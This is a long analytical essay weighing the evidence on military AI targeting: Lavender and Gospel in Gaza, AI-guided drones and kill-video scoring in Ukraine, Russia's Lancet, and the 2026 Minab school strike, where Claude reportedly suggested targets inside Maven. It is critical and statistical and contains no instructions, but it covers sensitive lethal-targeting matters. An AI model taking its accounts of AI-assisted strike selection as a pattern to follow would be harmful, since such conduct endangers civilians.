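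Middle East Eye reports an overall death toll of at least 53,000 at the time. The 8,900 named fighters are 17% of that total, which gives the widely quoted figure of 83% civilians. That calculation assumes that every fighter who died was on the list. The earlier estimate of 17,000 dead militants, out of about 45,000 deaths by December 2024, would put the civilian share at 62%. The military disputes the published figures.

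The total is uncertain too. The military says that the health ministry's data contain inconsistencies and false findings, and that Hamas controls the ministry. However, +972 reported early in the war that the ministry's totals did not differ much from Israel's own estimates. The ministry's count can also be too low. A surviving brother in the Malaka family said that most of the family's dead were never included in the count because their bodies were still under the rubble.

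Independent mortality studies, which use household surveys or compare overlapping lists of the dead, can account for deaths where no body was recovered. They are a good way to estimate how many people died and the age and sex of the dead. They can't reliably identify which of the men were fighters, because families may not know or may not say, and they don't record whether Lavender, an analyst or a soldier under fire chose the target.

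Casualty monitors provide more direct evidence because they study individual strikes. Airwars, a London group, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* covers the bombing of the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October, which killed at least 126 civilians and a reported 12 to 24 fighters. Israeli officers said the target was Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. Airwars' figures strongly support the conclusion that the military accepted very high civilian losses, but they are weak evidence about its software.

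The Israeli database doesn't measure Lavender's precision either. Many of the fighters in it may have died in ground combat. And if any names entered the database because of a Lavender score, a civilian the software had mistaken for a militant would appear as a dead fighter.

### The system and the policy

There is strong evidence that the systems functioned. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts had produced 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the Gospel produced 100 a day. In November 2023 the military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. It also claimed the system reduced civilian casualties, while critics called it unproven at best, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Kohavi's figures measure output, so they don't help resolve that dispute.

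Several insiders describe Lavender wrongly flagging the same kinds of people, such as civil defence workers, men who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had changed hands. Lavender therefore probably made these mistakes repeatedly, but nobody outside the military can say how often.

Whether the software did better or worse than people is even less clear. Two former officials told the Post that an internal audit had found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer, but that was only one component. B. took the opposite view of Lavender, saying he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right, since grief and anger could well have made officers worse at judging who was a militant. Testing this would have required giving the same files to Lavender and to officers working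 without it, then comparing their answers with later evidence.

Commanders, not software, decided to bomb junior militants at home, to accept up to 20 civilian deaths for each, to lower the threshold when targets ran short and to stop checking the results. Those decisions would have killed many civilians even if Lavender had never made a mistake. A policy can also define targets so broadly that any nomination counts as correct. In the first five days of the war, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the army calls power targets, mostly high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 that such strikes were meant to pressure Hamas by shocking civilians, while an air force commander said that every one had a legitimate military target. A former intelligence official said that every building in Gaza had something of Hamas in it. If that was true, and was enough to make a building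 a target, a system that picked buildings at random would have had a precision of 100%.

However, the policy depended on the software. Checking each human target the old way was slow, and the air force used up much of its list of vetted targets within days. Without some form of automation, the army could hardly have listed tens of thousands of junior militants, let alone tracked them to their homes. So the AI probably increased the number of homes the air force bombed, and therefore the death toll, even if it was as accurate as the military believed. This assumes the air force would otherwise have run short of targets and slowed down, but it might instead have bombed whole districts with less information. On 9 October, before the army had approved the wide use of Lavender's lists, its spokesman said the campaign's emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy".

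## What does the reported use in Ukraine show?

According to +972, the Israeli army stopped checking the results of many strikes in Gaza. Ukrainian drone units have a strong reason to document their results, because they can exchange videos of confirmed kills for equipment. Yet the best-known figure for AI in the Ukraine war, a rise in drone hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, comes from interviews, not from those videos.

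### Three kinds of software

Delta, the Ukrainian defence ministry's battlefield system, collects drone video, photographs, sound and text. It shows the enemy's reported positions on a map that commanders can open on a phone or tablet. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar that draws on dozens of interviews, describes several tools that feed the map. One is Zvook, a network of microphones used to detect drones and cruise missiles. The study gives Zvook's false-positive rate as 1.6% but doesn't specify whether that is a share of the alarms or of the harmless sounds, which are far more numerous.

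Other software looks for vehicles in drone video. A team called Avengers, part of the Delta project, trains models for this, and a streaming system called VEZHA lets several people watch a flight and log what they see. When Bondar wrote, people still did most of the classifying, while software helped decide which live videos deserved attention. After a flight, the VEZHA team used AI only on the hardest footage, such as blurred pictures from high altitude. People got the clearer pictures, so a simple comparison of error rates could make the software look worse than it is. By late 2025, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, AI was helping to sort front-line video.

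Guidance software takes over steering at the end of an attack. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft steered by the picture from its own camera, finds a target and locks on to it. The drone then follows the target's image, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Pavlov and Hunder (2025) report in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* that Ukraine had dozens of such systems by November 2025, some of them in thousands of drones. A pilot with the call sign Mex told them that without the software he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. The hit is evidence that the software can steer a drone to the selected object, but not that the object was a tank.

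Systems that steer drones to a target are starting to recognise targets as well. Mex's system could also recognise cars and motorcycles, which let it correct an inexact lock. *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, June 2026) relayed a ministry statement that AI in Ukraine's mid-range strike drones identifies targets in the final phase of flight. A hit rate for "AI drones" can therefore include both drones that follow a pilot's choice of target and drones that help make that choice.

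### From 10–20 to 70–80 per cent

The 70–80% figure comes from a study by Bondar, who supports it by reporting that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed it was correct. The study doesn't list the number of flights, the dates or the units, so readers cannot tell whether the figure is based on a count.

Agreement among people in the same field is weak confirmation if they have all heard the same number. In July 2024, Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, a government agency that promotes defence technology, had already predicted that AI could raise hit rates to 80%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones*. The later figure may be a measurement that confirmed his forecast, or people may be repeating the forecast as if they had observed it.

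The baseline for drones without AI is also uncertain. Makarchuk's estimates, reported by Reuters in the Kyiv Post, are higher than those Bondar heard from operators at the front.

| | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Makarchuk, July 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% (a forecast) |
| Operators quoted by CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | No figure |
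| CSIS's main finding | About 10–20% | About 70–80% |

Bondar concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed. That fits her figures only if the success rate without guidance is near 20%, the top of her 10–20% range. Starting from 10%, a rise to 70–80% would be a seven- to eightfold increase. Compared with skilled pilots, who hit 30–50% of the time, guided strikes would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

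It therefore matters who flew the AI drones. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. If most went to the best pilots, the comparison overstates the software's effect, because some of the difference is due to the pilots' skill. But they may have gone to novices, who can learn the automatic functions in less than a day, in which case the figures understate how much the software helped.

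The definition of an attempt could matter even more. Guidance starts only when the drone is within sight of the target and the pilot has confirmed the target, and many drones never get that far. In this invented example, jamming and crashes stop 55 of every 100 drones on the way.

| | Launched | Got within sight | Hit | Hits per launch | Hits per drone within sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 100 | 45 | 15 | 15% | 33% |
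| AI-guided | 100 | 45 | 34 | 34% | 76% |

Guidance more than doubles the hit rate by either measure. But comparing the manual drones' hits per launch with the guided drones' hits per lock would overstate the gain as fivefold, from 15% to 76%.

It is also unclear what counts as a hit. Bondar explains that Ukrainian forces expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", meaning it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily the weak spot where a strike would destroy it. If manual pilots counted only attacks that did the intended damage, they used a stricter standard.

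Even so, a large improvement is plausible under heavy jamming. Russian portable jammers protect roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and Bondar puts the average range for recognising a target in combat at one kilometre. A drone that locks on from that distance can cross the jammed zone without a signal from its pilot. The same software would help less against an unprotected truck. The average gain therefore depends on what share of targets have jammers, and nobody has published that figure for either group of drones.

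The figure grew as it was repeated. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought that year, about a million, and predicted "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if half the drones hit three or four times as often and the rest stay the same, total hits rise only by a factor of 2 to 2.5. The study's claim that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine doesn't add independent support, because it could be the same estimate in another form. A 12% hit rate means about eight drones per hit, and a 75% rate means 1.3.

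Some developers are more cautious. In Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He expects better results in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. No published count supports his estimate, but he sells such drones and has little reason to understate what they can do.

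Matviyuk and Bondar may both be right, because finding a target and reaching it are different tasks. If software recognises 45 of 100 vehicles and the drones then hit 75% of those, they hit about a third of the vehicles. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy would already be feasible in one-off demonstrations but that mass deployment was still a long way off.

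### Points for filmed kills

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme, or ePoints, began as a pilot in August 2024. Units upload videos of their kills to Delta, and staff from the digital ministry and the state communications service verify them, according to the Ukrainian news outlet NV. Units spend the points they earn on drones and other equipment in Brave1's online market. By 2026, 95% of drone units had signed up, and the scheme had delivered more than 181,000 items that year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

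Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This is much better evidence than the word of the Typhoon pilots at Mortain. An attacking drone's video cuts out on impact, so it can show where the drone was heading but not what damage it did. A second drone overhead can show whether a targeted tank burned and whether it was already a wreck. People outside the unit approve its claims, but they work for the government that promotes the scheme.

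A unit earns nothing for a miss, so it has no reason to upload a video of one. Suppose it launches 100 drones. Jamming brings down 50, another 20 miss, and 30 hit. A second drone films 24 of the hits, and the unit uploads those 24 videos, all of which the staff approve. The record undercounts the hits by six, and it can't be used to calculate a hit rate because it contains no failures. Wald's aircraft data had survivorship bias too, but he knew how many aircraft had taken off, whereas the uploaded videos don't show how many drones were launched.

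Points also influence what units attack. In August 2025 a tank was worth eight points and a drone pilot 25, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). If crews respond by hunting pilots, who may be harder to find and hit than tanks, their hit rate can fall even though their drones are as good as before. Kills can likewise rise because crews chose easier targets.

Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, sums up the approach as "The more you destroy, the more you receive." That may be a sensible way to distribute scarce drones, but it makes it harder to compare drones with and without AI guidance later. If the highest-scoring units also buy the most AI-guided drones, those drones will appear to work better partly because better crews fly them. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has since added an "innovation multiplier" to encourage units to adopt new technology. If the multiplier gives extra points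 for hits made with AI, crews will also have a reason to credit the AI for their hits.

The scheme's own effect is uncertain for similar reasons. It reportedly doubled drone units' kill count, according to the abstract of *War Games* (Shuster, 2025), an article in *Time* magazine. But more units were joining, and a unit that starts earning points for videos will film kills it used to leave unrecorded. The number of participants is also unclear. DroneXL (2025) reported 400 units, up from 95 in August 2025, whereas NV had counted more than 420 by mid-2025.

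### The decline of the Excalibur shell

An enemy can also quickly make a weapon's combat record out of date. This happened in Ukraine with Excalibur, an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to a set of coordinates but doesn't use AI to recognise targets.

The Excalibur shell had an excellent reputation before it was used in Ukraine. In the U.S. Army's *Picatinny's GPS-guided Excalibur artillery round deemed 'amazingly accurate' by troop*, a soldier who had fired it in Iraq reported a 92% success rate. In 2014 DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, reported that a newer version was 97% reliable in an operational test. But no earlier enemy had been able to jam GPS as Russia could.

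Patt told a congressional committee in March 2024 that Excalibur's "efficiency rate" in Ukraine had started at 70% and fallen to 6% after six weeks (*Too Critical to Fail*, 2024). He credited the example to Jack Watling of RUSI. Press reports of confidential Ukrainian assessments describe a slower decline from a lower starting rate.

| Account | At first | Later | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patt, citing Watling | 70% | 6% | Six weeks |
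| The Washington Post | Over 50% | Under 10% | Several months |
| Kyiv Post, summarising the New York Times | 55% in January 2023 | 6% in August 2023 | Seven months |

All three accounts describe a collapse, but the figures of six weeks and seven months are hard to reconcile. Patt may have been describing one part of the front, or the months just before the low point.

The final 6% hit rate is also uncertain. The assessments covered nearly 3,000 shells, but the Post notes that crews fired far fewer in the later months and that nobody observed where many of them landed. If observers had seen 17 shells land in August and one had hit, the observed hit rate would be 6%, but the true rate could have been as high as 29%.

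The reported costs also conflict with the 55% hit rate for January. The Kyiv Post reports that each successful strike cost $300,000 in January and $1.9 million in August, when one shell in 19 hit. The August figures imply a price of $100,000 a shell. At that price, $300,000 buys three shells, so one in three would have succeeded in January. Perhaps the assessments counted a "hit" and a "successful strike" differently, but neither newspaper's account defines a hit.

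Jamming is the most likely cause, but the shells' decline doesn't prove it. Crews may have entered inaccurate coordinates or skipped some of the laborious programming, and some foreign shells that don't use GPS also became less effective. The evidence from American guided bombs called JDAMs is more persuasive, because changes in their hit rate followed each side's moves and are harder to blame on careless crews. The rate fell within weeks of the bombs' introduction in February 2023. In May the manufacturer supplied guidance that resisted jamming better, but the Russians stepped up their countermeasures, and the rate reached a low in July.

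The JDAMs nevertheless had an overall hit rate above 60% for much of the year, which hides the low in July. An average hides such lows whenever a weapon's performance changes. Suppose Excalibur's hit rate fell by seven points every month, from 55% in January to 6% in August. If crews fired the same number of shells each month, the average would be 30.5%, even though the closest monthly rates would be 34% in April and 27% in May.

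The average becomes even less useful if crews fire a weapon less as it stops working. Suppose they fired 600 shells in January, 100 fewer each month through June, and 50 in each of the last two months. The average would be 42%, because they fired most of the shells while the hit rate was high. A gunner who relied on it in August would expect seven times as many hits as he got.

Drones that follow an image avoid GPS jamming, but the enemy can change how its vehicles look. In June 2026 RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that Russian trucks had appeared with zebra stripes. Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), said striped vehicles no longer look like the images developers used to train the software. He expected any one pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrained their models on thousands of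 pictures of it.

A detection rate could therefore fall and recover within a few months, much as Maven's scores drop in bad weather and rise when it clears. Patt told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine is most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. An analyst who needs six months to collect enough verified strikes will average over several versions of the software and several Russian responses.

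### Combat footage and "tested in Ukraine"

The footage that earns points is also valuable to companies. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, met Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, in May 2026 and afterwards said that partners could train AI models "on real data from a modern war". In return, Ukraine would get new systems sooner. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine has also offered its drone database to allies including Britain, which is helping to fund an AI centre in Ukraine's defence ministry.

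Real footage has smoke, blur, mud and half-hidden vehicles that a developer might not think to put in a test. The Avengers team keeps some of it as a validation set, which is never used for training and includes tanks under nets, in bushes and in different colours. A model that has only memorised its training images will do badly on this set. The team can also measure false positives, because it has labels for images without tanks as well as for those with them.

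The labels depend on what annotators noticed, so if a tank was hidden too well for them to see, a model that also misses it is scored as correct. Drones film where commanders send them, so even millions of images may include few ordinary streets far from the front.

Companies can use the war to sell their products as well as to collect data. Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine says middle-strike drone operations are increasing pressure on Russian military infrastructure* reports that Ukraine's ministry offers partners technology and expertise "proven in real warfare". Germany is to provide $600 million for Ukraine's mid-range and long-range strike capabilities. When such sums are involved, buyers have reason to ask what was proved, though sellers have an incentive to keep the answer vague.

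Bondar's study describes two drones from the American company Skydio that were both "tested in Ukraine", but the older one, the X2, failed. Russian jamming cut its range and broke its links to operators, which damaged Skydio's reputation. The company's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine and used what they learned in the X10D, which resists jamming and can fly without GPS.

Shield AI first flew its V-BAT drone at a Ukrainian test range against seven powerful jammers. In a second trial, Ukrainian forces flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a battery of Russian air defence missiles and passed on the coordinates for a successful rocket strike. Ukraine then ordered more than 200 of the company's drones. The trials were good evidence that the V-BAT could work under jamming, but one successful mission with the company's engineers on hand does not show how often it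 would.

### The Lancet

Russia's Lancet is a small drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. Russian sources claim that it recognizes and tracks targets automatically, and the main public evidence is videos of its strikes. As with the Ukrainian videos uploaded for points, the people who provide these videos have a reason to choose successful strikes.

The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, found problems even in that selection. In some footage of the Lancet-3, the target lock glitches, and in one case the drone misses and hits debris. The footage shows no attacks on camouflaged targets, and experts doubt that the drone is as automated as claimed. These failures are informative because the Russians had every reason to leave them out. They show that the faults occur, but not how often.

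Successful strikes show that the Lancet can hit targets, but they show less about how automated it is. A video of a drone flying into a howitzer can look the same whether software found the howitzer or an operator marked it. An investigator would need the drone's software or its records of the operator's actions to tell which happened.

Ukrainians can examine some of this evidence because many Russian drones, including those that miss or crash, come down on territory Ukraine controls. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who advises President Volodymyr Zelensky, has studied captured drones that can find and attack targets on their own. He said in an interview reported by Gwara Media (2026) that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in the use of AI drones. The wreckage supports his claim that Russia is using such drones, but it excludes drones that exploded on their targets, so it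 can't be used to calculate a success rate either.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that these were the first civilian deaths Ukraine had attributed to such a weapon. Specialists could examine the wreckage, but identifying the hardware doesn't establish why the drone exploded there. The software may have mistaken a civilian object for a military one, or the station may have been the intended target, since Gwara Media reports that Russian troops had used another type of AI drone to attack petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. If it was, Russian forces could count the strike as a success.

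## What does the 2026 campaign against Iran show?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran. That morning, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary American inquiry found US forces responsible. Staff had used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets for the campaign, so the Minab strike is a rare chance to examine whether the software contributed to a known error.

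### Counting targets

Anthropic's language model Claude was running inside Maven when the war began. It suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The other published figures cover longer periods and count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 | Targets that Claude suggested on the first day |
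| More than 2,000 | Targets that US forces bombed with Maven's help in the first 96 hours, according to American officials |
| More than 3,000 | Targets hit in "the first days", according to the Wall Street Journal |
| 13,500 | American strikes in Iran, according to Foreign Policy In Focus |

The first figure is a count of suggested targets, so it doesn't establish how many targets American forces hit that day. One target may also need several strikes.

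All four figures measure output, regardless of how many targets were valid. The strike on the school in Minab probably added to the count of targets hit, because the missiles struck the building American forces had aimed at.

Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and had added hundreds of new locations in the weeks before the attack. The rate of a thousand suggestions in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, therefore doesn't show how much thought each target got. Claude may have proposed new sites or ranked sites that were already on file. If it only ranked them, it would not have introduced new mistakes about what a building was, but it could have moved a site that was already misidentified to the top of the list.

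### The record of the building

The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026) reported that the site was originally part of the base and that it was unclear exactly when the school opened there.

American records still listed the building as a naval facility. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The imagery they used was seven years old, so it dated from about the year of the analyst's note and may already have shown signs of the change.

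The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Some of the target data that American forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The Minab record is therefore unlikely to have been the only one out of date.

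Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said that ignoring the warnings contributed directly to the strike.

### Approval and the missing checks

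Vetting, an extra check of the intelligence behind a target, is optional under American doctrine. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it remains unclear whether the command asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also said that the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

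The Pentagon had also weakened a safeguard against this kind of mistake. Soon after taking office in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply scaled back an office Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to an NPR report carried by The Public's Radio. Hvylya reported a 90% cut in civilian-harm assessment staff. Shortly after the war began, Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement".

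The cuts are a plausible contributing cause, because a reviewer assigned to look for civilians around a naval base might well have found a school on the same block. But no published evidence shows that the office, at its old size, would have reviewed this building.

### The strike and its victims

The fullest outside investigation comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which published its report on 17 September. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) summarises its reconstruction. Between 10.30 and 11.30 a.m., during the school week, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the lower floor of the school. Children moved upstairs, and a second missile hit the upper floor. The investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base next door. Because some were direct hits on the centre of the school, they concluded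 that the school was "the intended point of impact" and had not been hit by a stray missile meant for the base.

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike on the school, and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawks. The evidence against Iranian responsibility is strong. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, and Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate them. The best-known video shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base, not the school, so the evidence that one hit the school has to come from fragments and the pattern of damage.

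Counts of the dead vary. Amnesty International (2026) and Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) give several of the Iranian figures. Airwars (2026) keeps its own tally, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives an early count, and Egypt Independent carries a CNN report that quotes Iranian state media.

| Who gave the figure | Dead | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, in Shalev | 156 | 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician |
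| Independent investigators, in Shalev | 157 | 123 children |
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | Mostly children; at least 95 others wounded |
| Iranian authorities, in Amnesty International | 168 | At least 110 schoolchildren, by an early announcement |
| The Intercept, March 2026 | At least 175 | Mostly children |
| Iranian state media, in Egypt Independent | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |

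The number 168 appears once as the total and once as the number of children, so somebody probably confused the two. The lower count of children fits the other evidence better. On 7 March the Iranian authorities published pictures of 119 dead children, close to the prosecutor's 120 and the independent investigators' 123. A total of about 157 is therefore the best estimate, although the counts may come from the same local lists. *What we know about the strike on an Iran school* (2026) explains that AFP could not verify the toll because foreign media need explicit permission to report outside Tehran.

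### The investigations

An official told the Associated Press that the American military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Within about a week, internal reviews pointed to outdated intelligence. CNN's sources said a further investigation reached Central Command in April, and that the delay since then came from failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system.

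Officials have admitted little publicly. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the attack on the school "correlated" with an American strike. In June Trump said "nobody did that on purpose". In July members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of the investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

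In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the Minab school report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. By then it had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since the vote. By contrast, a public explanation of the Patriot clock error was available within a year of the 1991 Dhahran attack.

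The UN mission had no such access to American records. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the mission asked for information and meetings but received no reply. Iran did not let it into the country either. In UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, says the report drew on 73 witnesses, satellite and other imagery, experts, and 75 documents from the Iranian government. Those sources cover the whole report, most of which concerns Iran's repression of protesters. The evidence is good on where the missiles landed and what the building was, but weaker on what happened inside an American headquarters. For the latter, the mission relied partly on civil society groups, which also had no access to the Pentagon's files and judged that failures of verification, including outdated intelligence,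 were the most likely explanation.

The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that American forces had been reckless, meaning that they knew of a substantial risk that their target was civilian and struck it anyway. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the school to have been intentionally targeted. This is true of the building but could mislead, because the mission did not find that the forces set out to kill pupils. Human Rights Watch (2026) similarly said in March that the strike was no "blameless mistake", even if nobody had meant to hit a school.

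### People or software

Reports offer four explanations for the choice of target.

| Explanation | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The official record was out of date | Several news reports on the American inquiry, and the UN mission | Why nobody corrected it |
| Officials ignored warnings to recheck | Three anonymous sources who spoke to CNN | Who ignored them, and how much time they had |
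| Intelligence placed a senior Iranian commander at the site | A Reuters account of the UN report | Other news accounts of the report don't mention it |
| Maven recommended the site | A Bloomberg report, known here through another outlet | What "recommended" means, and whether Claude was involved |

The claim about a commander comes from Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), which carried the Reuters story. The claim about Maven comes from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI played a part, according to a March 2026 article in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

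All four explanations could be true at once. An old record could have described the school as a naval building, Maven could have proposed it as a target based on that record, and officers could have dismissed the warnings because they wanted to hit a commander before he left.

The case for blaming people is that they left the record uncorrected, skipped the checks and approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but the software could still be at fault. A person always formally decides when using a decision-support system, so this would be true of any mistaken strike, including one in which an officer merely accepted the system's suggestion.

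Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site doesn't establish that the software was at fault either. Maven might have found the building in recent images and wrongly classified it as military. It might have copied the classification from the official database. Or it might have taken a target that planners had approved years earlier and matched it with a missile. Only in the first case would the AI have misrecognized the building. In the second, it would have repeated a human error, though a system that presents old records as new recommendations can make them look better supported than they are.

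Automation bias is a reasonable suspicion, but no published record establishes how far the staff relied on Maven in this case. If the ignored warnings in CNN's account appeared in the same system that recommended the school, staff followed its recommendation but disregarded its warnings. Pressure to strike quickly would explain that better than a general faith in machines.

### Would the strike have happened anyway?

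If the same staff had planned the first day without AI, they would still have had a database that listed the school as a naval facility, and the school was next to a base that was a top target. They could easily have chosen it, just as American-led forces chose the wrong building in Belgrade in 1999. But they might have prepared fewer targets, and a minor building on the edge of a base might not have made the list.

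The answer depends heavily on when the building became a target. Maven was probably not necessary for the strike if planners had marked the building for attack years before the war, but the strike may have depended on software if the building was one of the hundreds of locations added in the final weeks. Newswav reports that it is unclear which of these happened. Maven's logs, if they survive, should contain the date the building was first nominated, its rank and the sources attached to it.

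It is unclear whether a slower tempo would have saved the school, since staff had reviewed the building more than once in peacetime without correcting the record. Still, officials who ignore warnings for "expediency" would presumably have had less reason to do so with another week. A school building doesn't move, so waiting for a new photograph would have done little harm. But if the commander story is true, waiting would have been riskier, because a person can leave while an analyst is checking. The haste would then have come from the kind of target rather than the speed of the software.

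Up-to-date data would very probably have prevented the strike. The UN mission found no evidence of military use of the school, so an accurate record would have removed the reason for attacking it, unless officers had been willing to bomb a working school to kill a commander. Of the three changes, this one has the most evidence. The failure is hard to classify as either human or technical, because someone had identified the site correctly in 2019, but the military's computers stored that information where nobody planning a strike would look.

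The case can therefore support an argument for more AI as well as for less. Software that searched both systems, or compared the target list with public maps, might have caught the error. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for this kind of automatic check.

### One failure and the error rate

The well-documented failure at Minab shows that a false record can survive several reviews, a written correction and a commander's approval. The same kind of error could affect any building whose use has changed since its file was last updated, so investigators know where to look for more.

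The Dhahran failure was useful in the same way, but a single software fault explained it. Several safeguards failed together at Minab, and outsiders can't tell which failure mattered most without the Pentagon's report.

What Minab cannot supply is a rate. One known error in 13,500 strikes is 0.007%, but that would be the error rate only if somebody had checked the other 13,499 and found them all correct. Nor does the horror of the case imply that errors were common. If each strike has the same independent chance *p* of hitting a wrong target, the chance of at least one such error in the campaign is

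1 − (1 − *p*)^13,500

| True error rate | Expected wrong targets | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 13% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.5 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 135 | Over 99.9% |

Learning of a single error does little to show whether a system's error rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. Someone who began by thinking the two rates were equally likely should still give the lower one a 43% chance. The error does count against a claim that the system almost never errs.

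Investigators studied the Minab strike because it killed so many children beside a recognisable school, so it also wasn't a random choice. A strike based on an equally old record would have drawn little attention if it had destroyed an empty warehouse, or a house in a village that no reporter could visit.

The number of other targeting errors is disputed. The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran, including the Minab school. Cooper replied that the other 38 cases had no connection with American munitions, according to Airwars (2026). The list contains one American error if he is right, and up to 39 if he is wrong about all the others, which would equal 0.3% of the number of strikes. The total could be higher, because the list leaves out homes, shops and vehicles. Not every damaged clinic would be a targeting error, though, since a blast can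 hit a clinic while destroying a real target next door.

Central Command's denials need outside checking. It also denies striking a sports hall in Lamerd on the same day. That strike killed 22 people, according to Anzalone. The UN mission attributed it to American forces and identified the weapon as PrSM, an American missile.

### What Central Command changed

The military has changed its procedures without publishing its findings. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has added more open-source information and strengthened the rules for updating information on old targets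 before a strike.

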